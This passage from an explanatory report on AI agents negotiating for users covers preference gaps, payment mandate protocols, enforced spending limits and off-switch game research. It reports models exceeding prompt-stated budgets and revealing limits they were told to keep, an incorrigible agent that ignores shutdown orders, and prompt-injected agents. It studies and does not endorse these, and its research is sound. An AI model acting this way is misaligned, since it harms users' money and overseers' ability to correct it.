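Even a patient user with a good agent can't give complete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to a problem that economists and legal scholars have long studied in contracts between people. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation that might arise. According to the paper, contracts between people are usually incomplete, and maybe necessarily so. An AI system's equivalent of the contract is its reward function, the score it tries to maximise. Ana's weights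 are a very small example. The paper describes the same gap here, between the reward function that designers specify and what the designers, users and other affected people actually value.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people interpret them using things outside the contract, such as law and custom. If Ana hired a human to find her a flat, she wouldn't have to mention that it needs heating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do. Today's language models can probably do this quite well when the missing detail is the same for everyone, because their training data includes a great deal about flats and what tenants want. They have much less information about what Ana in particular wants.

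Some of those personal gaps exist because Ana doesn't yet know what she wants. She may find out that she dislikes ground-floor flats only when she stands in one and sees people walking past the window. An interview beforehand couldn't have uncovered that preference, because she didn't have it yet, or at least hadn't noticed it.

People also leave out what seems obvious to them. The man with two snowboards presumably didn't think to tell Claude that one was enough. Ana might not mention her cat because she has lived with it for years and doesn't think of it as a term of a lease.

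Nobody can list every term in advance, particularly when the other side can invent new ones, as the landlord did by offering a discount for gardening. A longer questionnaire might have asked about gardens, but the landlord might then have wanted something else it didn't cover, such as having her take in parcels for the neighbours.

Preferences can also depend on how an agent asks about them. Baarslag and colleagues describe framing effects, in which people reverse their choice between two outcomes depending on whether they see them as gains or losses. A rent of €1,300 is €100 better than Ana's limit and €100 worse than she hoped. She may accept it if her agent reminds her of the limit, but refuse it if the agent reminds her of the rent she hoped for. In negotiations, people also often compare their own result with what they think the other side got, so Ana might be happy with €1,300 until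 she learns that the landlord would have taken €1,150.

This makes it hard to tell which answer reflects her real preference. One remedy is to ask the same question in two ways and treat the weights as unsettled if the answers differ. That takes more of her time but seems worth it for a lease. The framing also gives the agent some power over her, since it can steer her toward a particular instruction by choosing the comparison.

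People judge a deal by more than its terms. Baarslag and colleagues cite a questionnaire by Curhan and others that identifies four influences on whether people accept an agreement: how they feel about the terms, themselves, the process and the relationship. Ana's formula covers only the terms. If her agent wins €20 a month by insulting the landlord, her score goes up, even though she will need his help with the boiler in January. She could add his goodwill as a fourth issue, but it would be hard to measure. Telling the agent in plain words to stay polite would probably work better.

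### What agents missed in a book swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices (201 people, according to the French technology site Clubic) each brought a book they wanted to give away. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, then sent an agent to an open trading floor, where it pitched their book, haggled and made deals with other people's agents. The aim was to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy.

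The participants also ranked ten books by how much they interested them, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the agent's. The typical agent put 61% of pairs in the same order as the person did, while guessing would get about 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. A perfect score may not be possible, since the same person might rank the books differently a week later. But an agent that gets nearly four comparisons in ten wrong shouldn't make an important choice between two similar options without asking.

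The agents traded well once they reached the floor, and Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their participants. A market for books may exaggerate this problem, because taste in reading is hard to explain in five minutes, while a maximum rent takes one sentence. When people want a standard product at the lowest price, poor bargaining could easily cost them more than missing information. A flat is somewhere in between, because the maximum rent is easy to state but the kind of neighbourhood someone wants is hard to describe.

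Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did. Clubic gives the figures. Anthropic told half the agents to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher. Agents running on Opus, Anthropic's more powerful model, scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku, its cheapest. Scores ran from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report.

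Clubic reports that these scores used the ranking Claude had drawn up rather than the person's own, so they measure how well an agent did by Claude's estimate of what its principal wanted. If that estimate was wrong, a better negotiator could win the wrong book, just as Ana's agent could get her an excellent deal on a two-year lease. The 0.12 points are therefore good evidence that the stronger model trades better, but weaker evidence that its users enjoyed their books more.

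Clubic goes too far in concluding from the result that users gain more by choosing a powerful model than by writing careful instructions. The reported comparison between ruthless and cooperative agents varied their attitude, and an order to be ruthless contains no information about which books someone likes. Project Deal found much the same about aggressive bargaining. Users still have reason to say more about what they want, given Anthropic's own conclusion about missing information, and neither result justifies leaving details out. Both experiments involved Anthropic's own staff and models in low-stakes markets, so the exact numbers may not hold for leases or salaries.

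According to Realtid, the researchers compare agents with human representatives such as American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers, who must pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Anthropic has also reportedly considered having users sign a document confirming the agent's task, but people can sign a summary that leaves out something important, such as their cat.

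A test of the agent's understanding would be more useful to Ana, and a simple version would take her a few minutes. Before the talks begin, the agent could rank five sample leases as it thinks she would and show her the ranking. If it puts the two-year lease first, she can correct it.

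## How are an agent's limits written down and enforced?

An agent that understands Ana's wishes may still fail to follow them. Suppose she tells it never to agree to a rent above €1,400. The model will probably follow that instruction, but nothing forces it to. An ordinary program could instead check each lease before the agent can use Ana's electronic signature, and reject any with a rent above €1,400. That limit would be enforced, because code outside the model makes the check. Even if the landlord's agent confused or outlasted Ana's agent, the program would still reject a lease above the limit.

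### Budgets in a prompt

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models keep to a budget stated only in their instructions. They had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and properties. Five were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), two were from DeepSeek (V3 and R1), and two were versions of Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters). Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's prompt contained the retail price, a budget and an order to reject any deal above that budget. The budgets ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the seller's estimated cost, where the right result was always no deal.

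All nine models sometimes went over budget. GPT-4o-mini did so least often, at 0.36%, and the smaller Qwen model most often, at 11.76%. The strongest negotiator overall, o3, still went over budget at a rate of 2.73%. No model went over budget when the budget was at least the retail price, so only buyers with less to spend were at risk. Sellers were similarly told never to sell below cost, and all nine models sometimes did.

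The experiment's program also enforced a limit of 30 rounds per negotiation and ended the talks at that point even when a buyer was still pressing for a discount after the seller had named its final price.

A program that checked only the budget would still have let some buyers overpay. When buyers could spend 20% more than the retail price, some models paid more than retail while staying within budget. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, although the prompt said not to unless necessary. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less, and average discounts differed by up to nearly nine percentage points across budget levels.

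An enforced limit could remedy this, because it can be left out of the model's instructions. Those instructions could give Ana's agent a target of €1,250, while only the program holds her €1,400 limit. The agent then can't reveal the limit or bargain less hard because of it. But it may turn down a lease at €1,300 that she would have taken, unless it asks her first.

These were simulations with simple prompts, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the two sides had made a deal. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. Better models may exceed their budgets less often, but a user can't be sure that her agent never will, and a program that compares the price with the budget takes very little computing power.

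The check only works if the agent can't bypass it. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, argues that the system running the agent must require authorisation for risky actions. Settings in individual applications or tools are not enough, because the agent decides how to carry out a task as it goes. In Ana's case, a check in the letting agency's app wouldn't stop her agent from accepting the lease by email.

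### What a mandate contains

A program can enforce a mandate only if the mandate is in a form it can read. The most detailed public example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules that Google announced in September 2025 for agents that pay on someone's behalf. Its *Checkout Mandate* limits the shops and items, and its *Payment Mandate* limits the money. The table shows how their shared example, about a pair of trainers, fills in each part of a mandate.

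| Part of the mandate | In the trainers example |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | The buyer, through the company that provides the agent |
| To which agent | Whichever agent holds one particular cryptographic key |
| For what purpose | A limited-edition gold trainer, women's size 9 |
| With which seller | One named shop |
| Price | At most $200 |
| Quantity | One |
| Time | Expires an hour after it is issued |
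| Signature | Made with the agent provider's key |

A payment mandate can also restrict the card and the payment date, or allow repeated purchases. For instance, a user could permit one purchase a month, up to 12 times, within a total budget of $1,000.

Even a numeric limit can be ambiguous. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, and the trainers example correctly gives $200 as 20000. But a shorter example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, which is presumably in dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would enforce a limit of $20,000 instead of $200. The protocol is still a draft, so someone may well fix this.

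### One purchase, with the buyer present or absent

AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key (a secret number) to compute a code from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that private key and that exact document. If someone changes one character of the document, the check fails. AP2 also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document.

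In April 2026 Google gave the Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop it further. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that the current version, 0.2, added payments without the buyer present.

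Suppose Ana wants the trainers and is there to approve the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes roughly these steps:

1. Ana's agent fills a basket at the shop, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the items and a payment mandate for the money. Both contain a hash of the shop's statement, so neither can authorise a different basket.
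3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen with no language model behind it, shows Ana the details. She confirms with her fingerprint, for example, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the service that holds her card details. The provider checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the basket, and its payment processor checks the payment.
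6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If Ana wants the agent to buy while she sleeps, she has to set the limits beforehand. The agent states its interpretation of her request, and she confirms it on the trusted surface. The surface then signs "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and set limits instead of a final price and basket. When the agent finds suitable trainers, it fills in the final details in "closed" mandates, signs them with its own key and presents both sets. The shop and the credential provider check that the agent's key matches the one Ana authorised, and that the purchase satisfies the limits relevant to them. If the shop is unsure what she wanted, it can require her to come back and confirm.

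AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all of these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. The reason is that AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, the use of planted text to hijack a model, so the protocol treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might still pay Ana's full $200 for trainers worth $60, but it couldn't pay $2,000 or send the money to a shop she hadn't listed.

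Despite this protection, an agent could use one open mandate for two purchases at the same time. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to do this, but credential providers and processors can choose whether to reject the overlapping requests. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites other researchers who add a single-use check to AP2. It also proposes a separate protocol that reserves the money for each payment against both the per-purchase limit and the total budget before allowing the payment. Without that reservation, two $600 purchases that arrive together could each pass a check against the same $1,000 budget.

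Checking a limit can also reveal it. In AP2 the price limit goes to the credential provider and may also go to the shop's payment processor, but not to the shop. But the protocol lets one company fill several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments might learn that Ana would have paid $200. The shop has already signed its price by then, so it can't raise the price of these trainers, but it could use her limit to set the price of the next pair.

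AP2 covers payment but not the negotiation before it. The current version also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't specify what happens if Ana's agent passes the job to an agent she didn't choose.

### Other ways to prove authority

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, is similar to AP2 but puts more emphasis on the chain of authority. It has up to three layers of signed documents. A credential provider vouches for the user in a document that lasts about a year. The user then signs either the final purchase, in a document that lasts about 15 minutes, or a set of limits for the agent, in a document that lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. If the user sets limits, the agent signs the final details in documents that expire after about five minutes.

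AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. A 30-day mandate is convenient for an agent that waits for a price to drop, but a hijacked agent could misuse it for a month. A short expiry seems the better default, since users can renew a mandate more easily than they can recover money.

The Mastercard draft also separates limits that code enforces from descriptions that only give context. In its example of a delegated purchase, the user asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular tennis shop. Code can check the amount and the shop, but the draft treats product name, brand, colour and size as context. If the agent buys a child's racket for $80 from the right shop, the purchase passes both checks. AP2 can catch this mistake if the user approves exact product codes, as in the trainers example, but then the agent has much less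 choice.

South and colleagues propose a more general approach, authenticated delegation, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It lets an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for the action in question. They compare this to how a calendar app gets access to a user's calendar. *Provable Authority* describes such proposals as extensions of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for app permissions and logins.

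The payment protocols would fit Ana's lease badly, because they are designed around a basket and a price, and a lease covers much more. With authenticated delegation, the landlord's agent could confirm that Ana's agent may discuss terms but may not sign. That would help both sides, because the landlord would know not to treat a friendly message as an acceptance. Neither of them could tell from this whether Ana's agent was negotiating well.

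### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that whoever controls a particular key approved this exact text, and that nobody has changed it since. If the mandate also contains the agent's public key, it proves which agent received the authority. In a dispute where Ana's agent had a limit of $200 and a shop charged her $350, the documents would show that the charge exceeded what she authorised.

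It doesn't prove that the text says what she wanted. In AP2 the agent drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants it to do, and the specification leaves open how it works that out. So if Ana asks for running shoes and her agent drafts a mandate for fashion trainers, the misunderstanding is already in the text when she signs. Every later check will then confirm that the agent bought exactly what the mandate describes. Her signature may even make her position worse, because the shop now has evidence that she approved the wrong shoes. (Whether she would be legally bound is a separate matter.)

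These systems' own descriptions therefore slightly overstate what the systems prove. According to its documentation, AP2 provides proof of the user's intent. Mastercard calls its framework *Verifiable Intent*, but in announcing it, the company more accurately promised a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. If the man whose agent bought him a second snowboard in Project Deal had signed a mandate for a snowboard under $100, every signature would have been valid without showing that he wanted a second one.

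What a signature proves also depends on who signs. In one of AP2's arrangements, as in the trainers example, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user agrees on the company's screen. The signature then proves only that the company says Ana agreed. That may be enough for a $199 purchase from a reputable company, but it is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only Ana controls.

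### An arbiter that sets the price

The payment protocols check a price after the agents have agreed on it. In September 2026 the IT services company Cognizant published a demonstration in which code, rather than the agents, sets the price. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes the arbiter as an ordinary program that both sides must use for any binding deal. The agents can still search and talk, but the prices they discuss aren't binding. The buyer's side records a mandate with a private spending ceiling. The seller's side submits a private minimum, or floor, through a program that doesn't let the seller's language model choose the number.

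The arbiter takes the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the list price, which is U in the formula. If the seller's floor, S, is above U, there is no deal. Otherwise it chooses the price p that maximises

(U − p) × (p − S)

The first bracket is the buyer's gain, and the second is the seller's. The two gains add up to U − S, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The rule therefore gives the midpoint, p = (U + S) / 2, which is a simple case of John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem.

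In Cognizant's example, a holiday package has a list price of $1,050, the seller's floor is $910 and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000. The arbiter sets the price halfway between the floor and the ceiling, at $955, which is $45 better for each side than its limit. If the buyer's ceiling were $900, there would be no deal. The buyer must separately approve the offer before the system holds any money or completes the purchase.

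The midpoint rule has two weaknesses, both of which Cognizant acknowledges in general terms. The price can reveal the private limits, and a party can then change her limit to get a better price. A buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 who sees a price of $955 can calculate that the seller's floor is 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910, and the seller can work out the buyer's ceiling in the same way. The buyer could then decline the offer, lower her ceiling to $911 and get a new price of $910.50.

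Cognizant's later hotel demonstration, in *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), restricts repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions to stop this kind of probing. That blocks the simplest form of probing, but a buyer might still learn a lot by asking about the following night, if the hotel's floor is similar that night.

The other weakness is that both sides can gain by lying. Suppose the seller reports a floor of $960 instead of $910. The price rises to (1,000 + 960) / 2 = $980, so the seller gets $25 more. But if the buyer's ceiling is actually $950, they make no deal, even though any price from $910 to $950 would have suited both.

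Whether the lie is profitable depends on what the seller expects. Suppose, for example, that buyers report honestly and their ceilings are equally likely to fall anywhere from $900 to $1,050. The last column counts a failed negotiation as a gain of zero.

| Floor the seller reports | Chance of a deal | Average price if they deal | Seller's average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $910 (honest) | 93% | $945.00 | $32.67 |
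| $960 | 60% | $982.50 | $43.50 |

The seller does better by overstating its minimum price, even though this loses a third of all possible buyers. Buyers have the same reason to understate their maximum prices. Cognizant bans agents from filling in the mandate, which stops an overly agreeable model from giving money away. But the people and companies who choose the numbers still have an incentive to lie.

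A better formula couldn't remove this problem entirely. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can make every mutually beneficial deal happen when a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit and can't be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile. Their proof assumes that both sides take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no outside subsidy. For example, an arbiter could remove the reason to lie by fixing the price at $955 in advance and letting each side accept or refuse it. But then a seller with a floor of $960 and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 would miss a good deal. The theorem applies equally to people who haggle in person.

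The midpoint rule affects how a principal should write a mandate. If Ana enters her true ceiling, she will pay more than if she enters a lower one, but a lower ceiling would not record what she would really accept. She could have her bank enforce the true ceiling and give the arbiter a lower one, though she might lose some deals.

Both of Cognizant's articles describe demonstrations and report no trials with real buyers or sellers. The arbiter, which Cognizant calls a minimum viable implementation, considers only price. For Ana's lease, with a listed rent of €1,400 or more, it would set the rent at €1,275 whether the lease lasted one year or two. Both sides would also have to trust the company running the arbiter, because it would hold everyone's private limits.

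### What code can and can't check

Code can check any limit that can be written as a definite test on available data, such as a limit on price, date, quantity or payee. It can also check some conditions outside the deal, such as whether a venue is open. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, points out that the limits in Verifiable Intent cover what the user buys, from whom and for how much, but not whether the venue is open. The draft proposes a new group of limits for such conditions, which a program could check if it had a reliable source of data on them.

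AP2 also lets developers add new limits, but each needs a data format and an algorithm that decides whether a purchase meets it. Nobody can write an algorithm that decides whether a flat is quiet. Ana could use a substitute, such as a minimum distance from a main road, but a flat that passes the test might still be above a bar. A program can check that a deposit is no more than two months' rent, but not whether an unusual repair clause is fair. A second language model could give an opinion on the clause, which might be useful, but Ana would again be relying on a model's judgement rather than an enforced limit.

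Code can, however, detect new clauses. If Ana has approved a standard lease, a program can compare the landlord's version with it line by line. It can find the added clause about looking after the garden and withhold her signature until she has answered, though it can't assess whether the work is worth €80 a month.

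## When should an agent stop and ask, and will it accept the answer?

A program can withhold Ana's signature when it finds a new clause, but most choices in a negotiation don't trigger a check like this. Her agent has to decide which questions are worth her time, apart from the decisions she has reserved for herself. It also matters what the agent does if she says no.

### What an answer is worth

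An agent should ask if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to outweigh the delay and the interruption.

Take the two lease offers again, A at €1,300 a month for 12 months and B at €1,220 a month for 24 months. The agent doesn't know whether Ana has the short-lease weights (0.5 for rent and 0.3 for length) or the low-rent weights (0.7 and 0.1). When both were equally likely, asking raised the average score by 0.05. Suppose Ana then mentions that she may have to move for work, so the agent now assigns a 70% probability to the short-lease weights.

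| What the agent does | Score with short-lease weights (70%) | Score with low-rent weights (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A now | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Takes B now | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.604 |
| Asks, then takes the better offer | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.674 |

Without asking, the agent would take A. Asking is worth 0.674 − 0.62 = 0.054, so the agent should ask if the burden of asking is smaller than that. The whole gain comes from the 30% chance that the answer changes the choice to B. In that case B is worth about €51 a month more to Ana than A, so the question is worth about €15 a month on average, which is enough for most people to answer a text message.

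A question is most valuable when the two offers have the same average score, which isn't necessarily when the agent knows least about Ana. Here that happens when the agent gives the short-lease weights a 64% probability, and the question's value peaks at about 0.064. At 95%, the value is only 0.009.

The calculation assumes that a gain of 0.1 matters as much to Ana under one set of weights as under the other, which may not be true. If the agent gave the short-lease weights a 60% probability, B would have the higher average score, 0.622 against 0.61. But A would be better in euros, because a 60% chance of being €40 a month better off is worth more than a 40% chance of being €51 a month better off. Euros are convenient because Ana can compare them with the value of her time. But using them assumes that a euro matters equally to her under both sets of weights, and someone with the low-rent weights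 may well care more about money.

### Why an unsure agent lets a person overrule it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same logic to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure of the action's value to her, U, which may be negative. Switching off is worth 0.

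If the robot decides alone, its expected value is max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching off, where E means the expected value. If it waits, a human who makes no mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so the robot expects E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never worse on average, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

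*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It estimates that the booking could be worth from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books at once, the average value is 10. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

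The lease fits the same formula if U is the score of A minus the score of B. U is then 0.10 with probability 70% and −0.18 with probability 30%. Its average is 0.016 and the average of max(U, 0) is 0.07, so the difference is again 0.054.

Such an agent therefore has no reason to work around its user. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the off-switch game, the robot is corrigible because it treats a person's refusal as evidence that its plan was bad. If it treated being switched off as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting for an answer.

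### Where the argument breaks down

The proof assumes that asking has no downside and that the human never errs. Both assumptions matter more as the agent becomes more confident. Neth also considers an assistant that expects the hotel to be worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The gain is only 0.5, so even a slight delay or annoyance could outweigh it.

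A very small error rate is also enough to reverse the result. Neth points out that a noisy line might turn Alice's yes into a no. On these figures, the assistant does better by booking at once if it gets more than about 1.2% of her answers wrong. In Russell's example, it would still gain by asking even if it got almost 31% wrong.

A fully certain agent gains nothing from asking a human, so any chance of a wrong answer gives it a reason to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model of human error.

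Between these extremes, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact threshold. They assume that the agent's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that people make big mistakes less often than small ones. A parameter β measures how error-prone the person is. Someone with a β of €40 approves a deal that leaves her €40 worse off about 27% of the time. The agent prefers to wait if

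|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Suppose Ana's agent thinks a deal is worth €20 a month to her, with a standard deviation of €40. It should ask her if her β is at most €40. If it instead thinks the deal is worth €80 a month, it should ask only if her β is at most €10.

Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But if Ana's agent reasoned the same way after she gave a few hasty answers, it would consult her less and less without her agreement.

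Designers could try to prevent this by making an agent less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many options. An agent with accurate confidence would be better, though designers can't easily guarantee that either.

A wrong model of the human is a more serious problem, because the agent can be mistaken about what her answer means. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error reverses a sign in the agent's formula for human values in 10% of cases. The faulty agent calculates that a risky path is worth at least 2 whatever the human wants, while a safe path is worth 1, so no instruction can change its choice, not even an order to shut down. Half of the time, the human actually loses 50 when the agent takes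 the risky path. Her average loss from this error alone is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain at most.

The result improved when Carey hard-coded the agent to obey a shutdown order. The human could then gain 0.9 on average, but only if the agent couldn't avoid the situation in which she could give the order. This supports enforced limits, provided the agent has no way around them.

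For Ana, the faulty model might leave out her cat. If she turns down offer A because the lease forbids pets, an agent that knows only about rent, length and date may conclude that she wants a lower rent and pursue offer B, which also forbids pets. Asking her why she refused would fix this, because a plain yes or no doesn't tell the agent about the cat.

An agent may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting files and knows whether it suits an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system she has. The wrong code crashes an old system but does little harm to a new one. If the agent always asks a bare yes-or-no question, a human with an old system refuses everything to avoid a crash, and the average payoff is 1. If the agent runs the old-style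 code without asking and asks only about the new-style code, the average rises to 1.75, even though the human makes no mistakes in either case.

If the agent can tell the human everything it knows, she can safely make the decision herself, and with the same figures the average rises to 2. So a good question to Ana includes the full terms, the deadline and what the landlord's agent has said. Garber and colleagues also show that when the agent passes on only part of its information, its best policy can be to ask less often.

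*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes deference a separate goal that ranks above the agent's task, so deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. This avoids the problem of the overconfident agent, but designers still have to get a real model to adopt the ranking.

### Act or ask, trust or oversee

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a negotiation involves many. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a longer interaction. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and an added control layer decides whether the agent acts or asks. At the same time, the human decides whether to trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. This means the human can't stop an agent that doesn't ask, even if she is overseeing it. Overman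 and Bayati chose this rule to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

They prove that more autonomy for the agent can't harm the human under two conditions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which each side's expected payoff splits into a shared part and a part that its own behaviour can't change:

agent's value = Φ + a

human's value = Φ + h

The shared part, Φ, depends on what both the human and the agent do, while a depends only on the human's behaviour and h only on the agent's. If the agent switches from asking to acting at one point and its own value doesn't fall, then Φ can't have fallen either, because a stays the same. The human's value changes by as much as Φ does, plus any change in h.

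The other condition is that h doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from the questions. If both conditions hold, any such switch that benefits the agent leaves the human at least as well off.

Ana might not meet the condition on h. Her agent's questions could teach her about the rental market or help her discover what she wants, and she may like to know what is happening.

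The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two sides the same score. Overman and Bayati's experiments used a score with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. With a common score, the guarantee is true almost by definition, because whatever raises the agent's score raises the human's equally. The hard part is then defining an unsafe action. If the definition for Ana's lease doesn't cover agreeing to look after a garden, the agent can accept that work without asking and still get a perfect score.

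The guarantee weakens if the interests only roughly match. If each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's total reward by up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. One of the experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes the limit 400κ, so the human could still lose a lot over a long interaction from a small disagreement.

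In that experiment, an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal on a grid, and Overman and Bayati then put lava across the route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent with a random safe move. During training, violations fell from about 15% to zero. The rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2% as the agent and the human learned where the danger was. So an overseer who knows much less than the agent can still prevent harm if she can recognise it.

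The other experiment is closer to what a personal assistant does. It used 144 scenarios in which the user's request left out something important and the agent had tools such as email, payments and smart locks. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't specify an amount or whether to buy or sell. After training on 114 scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of them. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

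These rates would be excellent for a negotiating agent, but the test was easier than a negotiation. A second language model played the human, so it didn't get tired or busy. The scenarios had built-in risky steps with fixed probabilities of harm, and whenever the agent asked and the simulated human stepped in, the next step was safe. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to consult each other in a well-defined setting, but not that an agent would recognise a new kind of risk or that a real person would respond as reliably.

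### What is different about a negotiation

An offer can expire while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose Ana's alternative to both offers is to renew her current lease, which scores 0.40 under either set of weights (an invented figure). Asking first is worth 0.674 if the offers are still there when she replies and 0.40 if they aren't. Once the chance of losing both offers exceeds about 20%, asking first is worse than deciding without asking, even if the interruption itself is no burden to her.

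The agent can reduce this risk by asking Ana well before the deadline, or by asking the landlord's agent to hold the offer until the evening. Ana can also decide in advance what her agent should do if she doesn't reply. For a lease, the safer default is to let the offer lapse, since she can look for another flat more easily than she can get out of a contract.

Competition can make an agent less likely to ask, even if it would ask when working alone. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If only one waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither waits, both get 3. A system therefore does better by waiting if it expects the other to wait, and by acting if it expects the other to act.

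Agents for two tenants who want the same flat could face a similar choice. If Ana's agent expects the other one to accept within seconds, she may lose the flat if it stops to ask her. The landlord could remove the pressure by giving all applicants until the next morning, but he may prefer a quick deal.

Pauses can also reveal information. If Ana's agent answers every offer up to €1,250 within seconds but takes 20 minutes over €1,260, the landlord's agent can guess where the authority of Ana's agent ends. Ana's agent could hide this by waiting a random time before every reply, or by consulting Ana at fixed times whatever the latest offer is. Both methods slow the talks.

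A series of small concessions may never trigger a question. Suppose the agent raises Ana's offer from €1,220 to €1,390 in steps of €10. Under the short-lease weights, each step lowers the deal's value to her by 0.025. If the agent asks only when the amount at stake exceeds 0.03, it never asks, although the 17 steps together lower the value by 0.425. A better rule is to compare each new offer with the last terms she approved. If the limit is €50 above those terms, the agent would have to ask her before offering more than €1,270. Ordinary code can do that subtraction, so the rule doesn't depend on the agent noticing the pattern.

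There is no accepted standard yet for how often an agent should consult its user. According to NDTV Profit, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was studying the question as part of what it calls "negotiating norms". Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it was asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients in negotiations while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic is also considering how agents can judge the reliability of other AI systems without becoming more and more suspicious. It declined to comment, so it's unclear whether the work will lead to rules for its products.

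Lawyers are a sensible model in one respect, because they bring settlement offers back to their clients. But agents can exchange a hundred offers in a morning, which would disturb a client far more than a lawyer calling twice a week. A rule that an agent must report every serious offer would therefore need a much stricter definition of "serious" than a lawyer needs.

### Do current models accept limits?

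The theory describes what an ideal agent would gain by deferring. Today's language models aren't built as ideal agents, and Neth notes that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Whether a model asks when it should and stops when its user says no depends on its training, and developers can only find out by testing.
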